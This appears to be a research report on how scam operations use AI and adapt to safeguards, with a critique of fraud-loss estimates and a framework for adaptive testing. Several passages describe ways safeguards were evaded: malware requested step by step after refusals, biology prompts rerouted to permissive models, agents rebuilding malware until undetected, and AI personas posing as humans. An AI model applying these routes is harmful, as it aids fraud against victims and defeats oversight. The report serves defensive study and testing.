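# How fraud operations adapt to defences against AI misuse, and how to test safeguards accordingly

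## Organised fraud, its use of AI and the defences against it

Organised fraud is carried out by groups that run scams as continuing work, with roles, tools and suppliers. These groups, called fraud operations, usually reach their victims by phone or online, often from another country. In the United Kingdom, fraud makes up more than 40% of all crime, according to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026), which sets international standards against money laundering. Fraud operations now use AI to write and translate messages, to fake documents, faces and voices, and to keep conversations going. AI developers, messaging platforms, phone companies, banks and police try to stop them, but the operations adapt, so a defence that works at first may not work six months later.

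### The three stages of a scam

Most long-running scams go through contact, trust-building and extraction. OpenAI calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting, and academic authors use other names. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT users, very likely based in Cambodia and likely in or around the border city of Poipet. A typical case, assembled from its details, begins when a worker behind an invented dating profile writes to a stranger on WhatsApp. The chat turns romantic, and the new partner later brings up a "risk-free" investment in cryptocurrency or gold. The target pays in, then pays an activation fee to release a reward that does not exist, and sends a screenshot of the transfer as proof. But some scams are much shorter. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit with many corporate members, surveyed 58,900 adults for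 2026 and found that one scam in five was over within a day of first contact, according to its press release *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (IT Business Net, 2026).

The Poipet network used ChatGPT at every stage. Its members translated and generated messages, researched material for dating profiles, and made images of forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens. They also used it for office work, such as drafting staff announcements and keeping records of workers' debts and fines. Other operations clone voices and apps, or make deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person).

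It is hard to say how much fraud depends on AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) put AI-enabled fraud in the United States at $6.3 billion in 2025, about 4% of its estimate for all online scams and crimes. That figure is probably too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. In a GASA survey, summarised in its *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), 31% of respondents were unsure whether AI had played a part in the scams they encountered.

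### Three settings

Most of what outsiders know about how fraud operations change comes from three settings. One is the scam compound, where many workers, often trafficked and held by force, carry out online scams. Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026), in *A World of Deceit*, place the compounds of South East Asia at the extreme end of a range that also includes prisons, rented flats and offices that look like ordinary call centres. Muncaster (2026), in *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*, reports an FATF figure of 120,000 people forced to run scams in Myanmar alone. The FATF also sees a move towards smaller and more mobile sites, such as former casinos, apartments, coffee shops and moving vehicles. In Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026), it warns against mistaking a decline in visible mega-compounds for a decline in the networks or their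 money. Hundreds of people in a large compound do the same job under the same managers, so a trick that one worker finds can spread quickly.

Fraud-as-a-service is the sale or rental of tools, accounts, data and laundering to people who commit fraud. Once a workaround is for sale, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. Amerhauser and Goodwin, who use the broader term crime-as-a-service, list scripts, software for tracking victims, and potential employees among the things a newcomer can buy. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's findings from an October summit, also lists AI agents for rent. Some of this trade goes through guarantee markets, which are online markets, usually on a messaging app, whose operators hold payments in escrow between criminal buyers and sellers. Governments have begun to act against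 the suppliers. According to ACAMS Today, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, used a section of the USA PATRIOT Act against the Huione Group to target the infrastructure that turns scam proceeds into ordinary currency.

In a repeated impersonation campaign, an operation keeps posing as a trusted party, such as a bank, a police force or a victim's boss, while changing its phone numbers, websites and wording. Part of the Poipet network did this, posing as law enforcement and telling people to pay fines for serious crimes. Such campaigns are comparatively easy to follow because the impersonated organisation stays the same and can count what goes out in its name. In a statement in GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025), Amazon reported that more than 55,000 phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords or card details) and 12,000 phone numbers were taken down in 2024. It partly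 credited these takedowns for a 15% fall in customers reporting that impersonators had affected them. The count does not show whether the impersonators stopped or switched to another company's name.

### The layers of defence

A scam that uses AI can encounter six kinds of defence, roughly in this order. Many scams encounter only some of them. For example, model refusals don't affect an operation whose staff write their own messages.

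Developers train AI models to refuse requests that look harmful. They also run classifiers, separate programs that score the model's inputs and outputs so that the system can block the most harmful ones. Both defences rely almost entirely on the text of the conversation. That may be enough to stop a request for a fake arrest warrant, but it helps much less against the daily work of a scam, because a request to translate "good morning, did you sleep well?" looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a lover. The developer cannot tell from the text whether anyone sent the message or lost money over it. An operation can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers without the developer's classifiers, and a skilled user can remove the refusals.

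**Account bans.** Developers' investigators can study an account over weeks and trace its links to other accounts, which reveals far more than a single prompt does. In the Poipet case, OpenAI connected fake personas, forged documents, job advertisements and debt records to a single network, but its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI thought the operation might have dealt with hundreds of targets. It also found users writing about victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but it could not see the money and so could not verify the losses. It banned the accounts and took steps to make a return harder, but did not report the results of those steps.

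**App stores and messaging platforms.** An app store can inspect an app and the account that submitted it. Its reviewers may catch a fake trading app, but they cannot see the chat that persuades someone to install it. A messaging company knows how many strangers an account contacts and how often people report it. On an end-to-end encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the company cannot read messages unless a user reports them. The Consumer Federation of America quotes a GASA finding that 81% of scam attempts in the United States took place on platforms with direct messaging.

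**Telephone networks.** Phone companies can see the numbers, routes and volumes of calls and texts. They can block calls that carry a forged caller number, or texts that contain a known bad link. They do not normally know what the caller says, and a voice call made through a messaging app reaches them only as internet traffic.

A bank knows its customer's habits and something about the receiving account. The FATF recommends several tools that use this knowledge, including confirmation of payee (a check that the name the customer typed matches the name on the account) and powers to suspend a payment. Some banks also use machine-learning models to flag unusual transactions. But banks don't see the scammer's conversation with the customer. The customer makes the payment willingly, and scams "rarely leave a clear fingerprint in the payment itself", as Nuno Sebastião of the fraud-prevention firm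 Feedzai writes in GASA's 2025 report. The scammer may also have coached the customer to distrust the bank. Banks do detect some scams, often late. In New Zealand, 24% of victims learned of the scam from their bank or payment provider and 7% from their mobile phone company, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026), an AI-written article on a survey by GASA and the charity Netsafe.

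Police can demand records from the companies in every other layer and arrest people, but they mostly depend on victims coming forward. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that 9% of adults had lost money in the past year and 3% had reported a scam to the authorities, so at most a third of those who lost money reported it. The FATF regards the first 24 to 72 hours as critical for freezing funds. To act quickly, Hong Kong and Singapore seat bank staff with police in anti-scam centres.

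### How much money victims lose

Developers can count refusals and banks can count stopped payments, but neither count measures victims' losses. Estimates of worldwide losses come mostly from surveys and vary widely. The FATF's November 2026 report on compounds uses a figure of $500 billion a year, though Muncaster, describing the report, does not say who made the estimate. In March 2026, Amerhauser and Goodwin put losses for 2024 at more than $1 trillion, or almost 1% of the world's GDP.

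The two numbers are not evidence that fraud halved. Both are close to figures GASA published, $1.03 trillion in 2024 and $442 billion in 2025. Other bodies have repeated these figures. FATF material on its anti-fraud toolkit gives the $1.03 trillion and cites GASA's survey report. *The global scam economy hit $442 billion in 2025* (2026) credits that number to INTERPOL and treats GASA's survey as corroboration, but two independent estimates are unlikely to agree to the nearest billion. A reader who finds four different world totals may be looking at one series of surveys.

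GASA changed its method between those two years. Earlier editions extrapolated to the whole world, while the 2025 total covers only the 42 markets in the survey. GASA also threw out at least the top 2% of reported amounts, and up to 5% in some countries. This second change can matter a lot, because the total depends on the average loss:

*total = share of adults who lost money × adult population × average loss*

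Suppose 99 victims lose $500 each and one loses $500,000. The average loss is $5,495, but without the largest loss it is $500. Trimming extreme values removes typing errors and wild exaggerations, but it can also remove real losses, such as the $800,000 of retirement savings lost by the man in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026).

Eric Priezkalns, in Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, accuses GASA, somewhat unfairly, of not explaining the drop. The explanation is in the methodology notes near the end of the 2025 report. His stronger point is that Feedzai, GASA's partner in both surveys, sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in high loss figures.

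The method changed again in 2026. GASA's *Measuring What Matters* explains that respondents now pick a scam type from a list before any question about losses, and confirm or correct the larger amounts. GASA also discards losses above a household's annual income unless the respondent can account for them. The share of adults who lost money came out at 9%, against 23% the year before. (Exposure is shaky as well: the press release has 64% of adults encountering a scam, and GASA's own web page has 75%.)

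New Zealand's surveys show how much a change in questionnaire can affect an estimate of national losses. In 2025, 225 of 1,000 respondents had lost money, an average of about NZ$3,352, which produced a national estimate of roughly NZ$3 billion. In 2026, 90 of 1,180 had lost money, an average of NZ$1,623, and the estimate was NZ$503.5 million. Because the 2026 estimate rests on only 90 people's losses, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million. The share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed, from 82% to 83%. A bank or AI developer that had launched a safeguard between the two surveys could have cited a five-sixths fall in losses as evidence that it worked, even though the fall came largely, perhaps entirely, from the change in questionnaire.

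Two estimates for the United States give similar total losses but very different numbers of victims. GASA's 2025 survey implies that 59.6 million victims lost $1,087 each, or $64.8 billion in total. Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) reports nearly the same total from only 15 million victims, or about $4,500 each, so the agreement between the totals is less reassuring than it looks. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, which extrapolates from crimes reported to the FBI to reach $148.2 billion, over seven times the reported amount. That figure depends heavily on the assumed share of fraud that goes unreported.

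Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counts only reported losses. Its *Continued action critical to combat fraud* puts them at A$2.18 billion for 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024. This total leaves out victims who don't report, but it is a decent guide to whether losses are rising or falling if the method and people's willingness to report stay steady.

Even with its stricter 2026 method, GASA estimates fraud at $136.5 billion across 13 Asian markets. It therefore seems fairly safe to put the world total above $100 billion a year, but not to give a much more precise figure.

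### Static and adaptive evaluation

Because the loss figures are so rough, the people responsible for a safeguard also need to test it directly. A static evaluation tests it at one time against a fixed set of cases, for example by sending a model 500 scam requests and counting how many it refuses. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and changes approach before the next one.

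Testers can check a safeguard once against a list of known weaknesses, or they can spend several days trying to get past it, changing methods when one fails, as a fraud operation would. The second approach can find weaknesses that are not on the list.

Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks is cheap, and developers can repeat the test exactly to compare one version of a model with the next. Results from adaptive tests, in which attackers change their methods in response to the safeguard, are harder to compare because they depend heavily on the attackers. Such results mean little unless the testers also state how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and how many attempts they made.

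The same distinction applies outside AI companies. A bank that runs a new detection model over last year's fraud cases is doing a static evaluation, since the scammers in those cases had no chance to react to the model.

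## Establishing that a fraud operation has adapted to a defence

An adaptive evaluation imitates attackers who learn, so its designers need to know how real fraud operations respond to defences. Adaptation is a change that an operation makes because of a defence, and it is hard to identify because operations change all the time, often for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose a scam compound moves from one messaging app to another a month after the old app's owner bans hundreds of its accounts. The bans may well have caused the move, but perhaps the compound has a new manager or has started targeting a country where everyone uses the new app.

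### The learning cycle

A fraud operation adapts through a learning cycle, and each step leaves its own traces. Its members try something, look at the result, change their approach, record what worked and share it with colleagues or other groups.

Testing ways around a defence leaves the most evidence, because whoever runs the defence can log every sign-up, prompt or message. Unlike ordinary use, experiments appear in the log as many nearly identical attempts that differ in one respect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extreme example from outside fraud. An AI lab that wanted to copy the reasoning of Claude, Anthropic's model, sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. The vast majority failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked.

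Reading the result mostly happens out of sight, but what an operator does straight after a refusal or a ban is a good clue. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-language operators asked ChatGPT for malware code step by step after it had blocked their direct requests. Victims give murkier feedback. One who stops replying may have spotted the scam, or may just have run out of money. Some operations collect this feedback systematically. A China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps, on which AI personas passed as real people, kept track of the users who had begun to suspect a bot. (Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001. GTG is its prefix for groups that misuse AI.)

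To see what a fraud operation changed, an investigator has to compare old and new versions of its messages, apps or websites, which is only possible if someone kept the old ones. AI can help operations make these changes faster. OpenAI banned a group that used ChatGPT for phishing emails and scripts, and listed "quicker adjustments when something failed" among the advantages the group sought.

Records are rarer and more valuable, because they can include the reason for a change. The dating-app studio's developer documentation described an interface component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. Some records are now instructions to an AI agent. One Iranian opposition influence operation kept memory files for its shared agent, with lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection. Police may find such records on seized computers, and AI developers may find them when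 operators paste them into a model or have it write them.

A workaround is visibly spreading when it appears in several groups, or when someone sells or teaches it. For instance, a local state security bureau in China turned its way of using Claude for surveillance into a manual for the rest of the bureau. But similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that a method has spread. Anthropic also found two Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or staff and had independently used Claude to solve the same technical problems.

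### Traffickers, safe-crackers and phishers

Researchers described this process long before scammers had language models. In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, Kenney (1999) asked why the Colombian government could not reduce drug production and transport by groups that were presumably weaker than the state. Kenney's *From Pablo to Osama* (2006) gives much of the answer, which it calls competitive adaptation, in which traffickers and the agencies chasing them each learn from experience and adjust to the other. Traffickers build what they learn into practices and procedures, so the knowledge can outlast the person who found it, and they keep the routines that bring satisfactory results.

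But recording and spreading knowledge is risky for criminals. Kenney describes a conflict between concealment, which favours telling each member as little as possible, and coordination, which requires people to talk. In what he calls a wheel network, a core group directs outlying groups that do particular jobs. If the leaders keep the important knowledge in their heads, their arrest can cripple the network. In a chain network, independent groups deal directly with one another, so police have no central leader to arrest, but the network may take longer to recover when it loses a group. If a workaround survives the arrest of the person who devised it, an investigator can infer that somebody had recorded it or passed it on.

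In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, the criminologist Paul Ekblom (1999) treats crime prevention as an arms race like the one between predators and prey. In the short term, blocked offenders may just move to other targets. Over decades, both sides keep redesigning their methods, and a defender who stops doing so falls behind. Ekblom also thinks the "breathing space" a new defence provides is shrinking, because technology is changing faster.

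His best example is the safe. By 1900 safe-makers were using manganese steel to resist drills. After the First World War, safe-crackers cut through the steel with oxyacetylene torches, and the makers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. The crackers then attacked the locks, and later used diamond-tipped drills until new laminates broke most of the bits. Meanwhile, better alarms gave them less and less time to work. Those who could not get the expensive equipment and expertise to defeat the alarms had to give up, and safe-cracking almost disappeared. The example shows that an arms race can end, in this case largely in the defenders' favour.

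The main contribution of *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook employees Stein, Chen and Mangla, is its account of timing. It divides the contest between attacker and platform into four phases. During Attack, the platform has not noticed the attack. During Detect, it has noticed but is still preparing a response. During Defense, the response works. During Mutate, the attacker has realised that the response works and is looking for a way round it. The attacker has the advantage in Attack and Detect, so the platform tries to shorten those phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate. Defense and Mutate together make up the adaptation lag, the time from the start of a defence to the first working workaround.

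Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding from attackers that their messages were being blocked. A suspected phishing account could still see its own messages, but the intended victims could not. The Mutate phase lasts longer if the filter relies on something that is hard to change. Attackers can easily reword a message, but sending it from different internet addresses is harder.

### A test in five parts

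*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* reproduced the same cat-and-mouse pattern in a simulation, which makes the general idea that operations adapt to defences more credible. Someone responsible for a safeguard needs to know whether a particular operation adapted to a particular defence. Five things together make a good case that it did.

1. **A dated defence.** Someone switched on a filter, banned accounts or changed a rule at a known time, and the operation ran into it.
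2. **Behaviour before it.** Records show how the operation worked before that date.
3. **A change after it.** Comparable records show that the operation later worked differently.
4. **A link between the change and what the defence blocked.** The change restores what the operation had lost, and ideally has little other use.
5. **No better rival explanation.** The investigator has checked for other causes and found them wanting.

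The strongest evidence of adaptation is often a change that would be hard to explain without the defence. Stray punctuation in the middle of a phishing message makes it look worse to the reader, so its most likely purpose is to get past a text filter. Better English is weak evidence of adaptation because it helps a scammer whether or not a defence exists.

Adaptation has four main rival explanations. One is turnover, in which old offenders leave and new ones arrive with different habits, so average behaviour shifts even though no individual has changed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses "adaptation" for a slow process across the whole population of offenders, so some turnover might count under its definition. For judging a safeguard, it is better to track a single operation by things it seldom replaces, such as its code, its staff or the accounts that receive its money.

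Survival is easier to miss. A defence may remove the groups that used the blocked method and leave those that always used another. Brookings' *Drugs and drones* argues that drug enforcement has often done this, removing the least competent traffickers and leaving the most adaptable. Suppose that 80 fraud groups use bought accounts and 20 use stolen ones, and bans shut down 60 of the groups using bought accounts. The share using stolen accounts rises from 20% to 50%, although no group has changed its method. The defence is worth keeping because it has removed 60 of the 100 groups. If those 60 had switched to stolen accounts instead, it would have achieved very little. Counting groups as well as percentages is usually enough to distinguish survival from adaptation.

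The general spread of technology can also look like adaptation. If every scammer starts using a new translation tool in the same spring, some will happen to start just after a ban. To tell the two apart, investigators can compare these scammers with similar groups that the defence did not reach, perhaps in another country or on another platform. Facebook's system allowed for a similar comparison through holdouts, which are cases set aside to evaluate how well its classifiers performed.

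Better detection can change the number of offenders caught even when their behaviour has not changed. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They accept that improved detection may have contributed. An investigator can check for this by running the new detector over the old records, if they still exist.

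### One clear case and one doubtful one

A fairly clear case of adaptation comes from outside fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where it offers no service. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that got round its regional blocks. Before the ban, the platform's developers had used grey-market resellers and fake accounts. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

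This meets most of the test. The month of the ban is known, and the investigation covered the operator's behaviour before and after it. New identities directly replace what a ban removes. Because Anthropic was following one operator, turnover and survival cannot explain the change, and a general shift to consumer subscriptions is unlikely to have happened in those same weeks. Better detection is harder to rule out, because Anthropic does not give the subscriptions' registration dates and some could have existed unnoticed before May.

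After the ban, the same platform's developer also changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if prompts that Claude normally rejects still reached Claude. This rerouting was an adaptation to Claude's safety classifier and refusals, and it had begun earlier, since the platform was already sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model before May. The ban probably had little to do with it, although an investigator could easily mistake the change for a response to the ban.

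Within fraud, Stein and colleagues' account of phishing on Facebook comes close to establishing adaptation. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends of each hijacked account, and Facebook filtered the messages by text and volume. The phishers then added punctuation, HTML tags and images. When Facebook turned to internet addresses and other signals, they had to route their attacks through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies. Two successive changes, each suited to evading the latest filter, are hard to attribute to chance. However, the paper dates these events only to "several years ago" and does not establish that the same phishers were responsible throughout.

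OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains a much more doubtful case. A scam network had em-dashes removed from its text when many people online were discussing them as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI thought this suggested that the scammers knew of the discussion, and they probably did. But it is not clear what the defence was. Readers became suspicious of em-dashes gradually, with no clear start date, and OpenAI does not compare the network's earlier messages with its later ones. Many honest people delete em-dashes for the same reason, so a spreading habit explains the behaviour about as well as adaptation does. Older logs from the same network with the dashes left in would strengthen the case for adaptation, as would signs that targets had begun to challenge the messages.

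### Where the evidence comes from

Developers' threat reports are the best source for linking a change in an operation to a defence, because developers can read what operators typed. But they are a poor guide to how common a workaround is. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, which makes fraud operations look more inventive than they are. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The reports also cover only operations that someone caught, so they miss any whose workaround succeeds completely, which makes fraud operations look less successful than they are. Nobody knows whether the selection for novelty or the absence of uncaught operations has the larger effect.

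A developer also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas, another company's small model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image-editing model for its pictures. If such an operation moves its conversations to a competitor's model after a ban, activity stops in the first developer's logs, just as it would if the operation had shut down. Even complete logs leave out a good deal. OpenAI found chats in the Poipet network about detention and escape attempts, but could not determine any individual's circumstances from them.

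Insiders can explain why a group changed, which outsiders have to guess. They can also correct outsiders' mistakes. One of the former traffickers Kenney interviewed, a broker in a Florida prison whom he calls Néstor, said that the media and the US government had invented the Colombian "cartels". Other former traffickers and several scholars agreed. But the insiders researchers can reach have usually been caught or have left. They may remember dates badly, and some have reason to exaggerate their own cleverness or protect friends. Workers from scam compounds may also know that the script changed without knowing why.

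Market data, such as listings and prices on guarantee markets, can show when a workaround went on sale and so how it spread, but a listing is an advertisement and may be false. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. Customers' requests went to a different model, and the group's software stole their login details, so the offer was not a working way around Anthropic's restrictions. Market data also excludes workarounds that operations build for themselves.

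Victim reports cover operations that nobody has caught, and many reports together can show roughly when a script or channel changed, but they seldom show why. The people on the studio's dating apps could not even tell which profiles were human. Reporting also appears to be patchy, since fewer people in GASA's survey told the authorities than lost money.

A developer's log and a market listing that indicate the same change are stronger evidence than two developers' reports, because logs and listings go wrong in different ways. Developers pass each other leads, so their reports may share an origin. Anthropic, for example, found a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI.

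### A learning cycle run largely by machine

The fullest example of an automated learning cycle comes from espionage. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, defence bodies and drone makers in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. They then placed it on servers, ready for use. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows.

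The agents thus did the trying, reading and changing, while people improved the stored instructions. A detection set off each rebuild, so the link to a defence is very strong. Anthropic does not report how many rounds or how long a rebuild took, so nobody can calculate an adaptation lag from the case. It concludes that capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can deploy them, but qualifies this with "at least in theory".

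The published cases show fraud groups automating much of the scams themselves, but much less of how they adapt to defences. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating-app studio's personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Its software recorded who was suspicious, but Anthropic does not describe it revising its own approach in response. Another criminal group, GTG-50020, had bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got through CAPTCHAs and identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later. There is also no report of these bots redesigning themselves when a check changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam that targeted young men in Indonesia and mixed manual prompting with an automated chatbot. It calls even that combination unusual.

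Feedback may explain the difference. An attacker can often get a quick, clear verdict on malware from a security product before any victim is involved. A romance scam can take weeks to succeed or fail, and the reason is often unclear. But some fraud defences, including sign-up checks, spam filters and model refusals, also give quick verdicts. If fraud groups automate the whole cycle, they will probably start with these defences. Hiding the verdict, as Facebook did with suspected phishers, should work against AI agents too, at least until they learn to check from the recipient's side whether a message arrived.

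## Tracing how scam compounds learn

In the scam compounds that researchers know most about, people rather than AI agents do most of the learning, and only some of them see the results. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who does what. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 insiders about romance-baiting, their name for romance scams that end in a fake investment. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team also interviewed five scam victims.

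The researchers reached the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. The sample therefore over-represents people who got out, and provides more evidence about life on the scam floor than about the bosses' plans.

### Who sees what works

A compound's managers provide offices, dormitories and food for several scam companies, and arrange protection from local authorities. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors drew and staffing figures that its HR staff confirmed. 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13%, about 40 people, took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and set strategy. These percentages come from a single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described the same systematic hand-over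 from junior to senior staff.

Low-level workers try to draw in targets by sending scripted messages to large numbers of people under strict quotas. A Malaysian survivor said workers had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether the target was worth more effort.

Workers and senior staff see different parts of a scam's outcome. The worker sees whether a target replies and seems fond of the invented persona. Once the relationship is stable, senior staff take over the account and see whether the target pays. One former worker did not know how the company got the money, because another team handled that part. A worker could become very good at charming people who never invest, and only senior staff would notice.

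The senior staff also make most of the changes. They refine the scripts, while in-house specialists build deepfake and translation tools. Some companies have a materials team. If a worker tells a target that "she" is on holiday at the beach, the team quickly supplies a beach photo.

Scam compounds put what works into playbooks and training. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about that work and the woman would still seem to have her own money. Somebody had evidently thought about which questions trip workers up, and new workers who are given the finished persona do not have to discover the problem for themselves.

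From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in text and copied out the result, mostly to polish their tone, translate, or draft a reply from the chat so far. In some companies managers handed out prompts that had worked, such as a request for a Spanish translation in a warm, affectionate tone. Gressel and colleagues classed these prompt libraries as "emerging", meaning that fewer than 35% of the interviewees described them. Using AI was therefore much more common than recording which prompts worked.

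Forced labour probably slows this learning. Team leaders answered workers' questions, but also reported workers to what one insider called the "punishment team". Workers who missed their quotas faced threats of violence. A worker who notices that a script has stopped working has good reason to keep quiet, since a manager may well blame the worker instead of the script. Gressel and colleagues did not study this directly, but it fits what they heard. The prospect of promotion has the opposite effect. Supervisors were better paid and could come and go freely, so an ambitious worker had some reason to tell the boss about a trick that worked.

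A company also loses knowledge when workers leave. Those who escape, or whose families pay a ransom, take with them whatever they knew that wasn't in the playbook. Scripts limit this loss because newcomers with no experience can start from them, but they also leave little room to experiment. One survivor recalled that workers "just had to copy and paste".

Managers can learn what workers don't tell them by reading the chats themselves, and they can buy software for this. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, together with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One tool, SCRM Champion, combined accounts on 15 messaging and social platforms in a single dashboard. Its makers advertised performance reports on workers and "sentiment analysis" that tracked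 the target's mood. Another, KT Smart Translation, stored chats and could translate them for Chinese-speaking overseers. It also had a role-play chatbot that stored what users taught it about a profession, so one worker's research on gold trading, for example, could help in later conversations.

Managers can use such tools to compare hundreds of chats without asking anyone to admit failure, but the tools don't show why a target stopped replying. It is also unclear how much managers used the mood tracking, because Di Girolamo worked largely from source code, websites and advertisements.

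### Workarounds that insiders described

A Chinese survivor from Sihanoukville in Cambodia explained why one operation moved its targets from app to app. WeChat had strict rules, so workers found an excuse to move targets to QQ, another Chinese messaging app, and later to foreign encrypted apps. They also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps, supposedly as a sign of commitment but actually because the operation's dating accounts were about to change and a target who still had the app might have noticed. This account is good evidence of a link between a defence and a workaround, but it does not pass the full test for adaptation because there are no dates for WeChat's rules or for the move to QQ.

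The instructions about AI are harder to interpret. Thirty of the 34 interviewees had instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The most likely purpose was to hide from OpenAI, but a VPN also hides traffic from a local internet provider. The researchers also had no earlier period to compare with, because the practice was already common when they started asking.

Insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese AI models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. This matters to American developers because, if an operation follows those orders, it has fewer models to switch to when it loses its ChatGPT accounts. But some operations may not follow them. CloudSeven, a staff-monitoring program in the same suite as SCRM Champion, could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and several other Chinese ones.

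### Why compounds still used people

None of the people Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a scam company that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI, even though staff mostly send scripted text, which looks easy to automate. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API, which lets software use a model automatically. Gressel and colleagues list four reasons for a syndicate to try automation: lower costs, more conversations at once, less exposure to raids, and better results. The last reason rests partly on their own week-long experiment, in which an AI agent won more trust than human partners did.

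A trafficked worker can cost a company very little. Compounds inflate the price of amenities and add it to workers' debts, and one insider got a bill for "breathing seaside air". Unlike an AI model, a worker can also bring in a ransom, and one family paid $40,000.

In Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (2025), a survivor of KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, recalled that many of his fellow workers used the free version of ChatGPT. Reuters could not fully verify his account. If he was right, managers were comparing paid AI with forced workers who had free AI, which is much harder to beat on price.

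Gressel and colleagues publish neither the cost of a worker nor the API prices that their insiders had in mind. It is still possible to work out how cheap AI would have to be. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for text the model reads as well as text it writes. So:

*break-even price per million tokens = monthly cost of one worker ÷ millions of tokens needed to do that worker's job*

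The inputs to this calculation are assumptions. Suppose a worker talks to 100 people a day and sends each of them ten messages, 30 days a month, for a total of 30,000 messages, and that the model handles 3,000 tokens per message if the software keeps short summaries of earlier chats, or 15,000 if it rereads long stretches of them. With summaries, the job takes 90 million tokens a month. If the worker costs $600 a month, the break-even price is $600 ÷ 90, or $6.67 per million tokens. The table gives the same calculation for workers who cost less or more.

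| Monthly cost of a worker | Break-even price, 3,000 tokens per message | Break-even price, 15,000 tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $3.33 | $0.67 |
| $600 | $6.67 | $1.33 |
| $1,200 | $13.33 | $2.67 |

Automation saves money if a developer's average price for text read and written is below the figure in the table. At $2 per million tokens, AI would be cheaper than the worker in every case with short summaries. With long rereading, it would be cheaper only if the worker cost $1,200. A company with a competent programmer might therefore reverse the insiders' calculation by storing conversations more compactly, even if prices didn't fall.

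More expensive labour would have the same effect. If raids force a company to move its staff, bribe more officials and replace workers who escape, the cost of each worker could double, and the company could then afford to pay twice as much for AI. Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on compounds to push syndicates towards automation for much the same reason.

The calculation leaves out some costs of automating. A company would need developers and would lose money whenever a provider banned it. A provider could stop every conversation by banning the one API account that ran them, which is easier than banning hundreds of workers on separate free accounts. The calculation also leaves out any difference in revenue. If an AI persona persuaded even slightly more people to invest, the extra money could easily exceed the cost of the tokens. People would probably still handle the final stage, because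 it is short and determines whether weeks of work bring in money. All the insiders agreed that companies gave this stage to senior specialists.

### From October 2025 to July 2026

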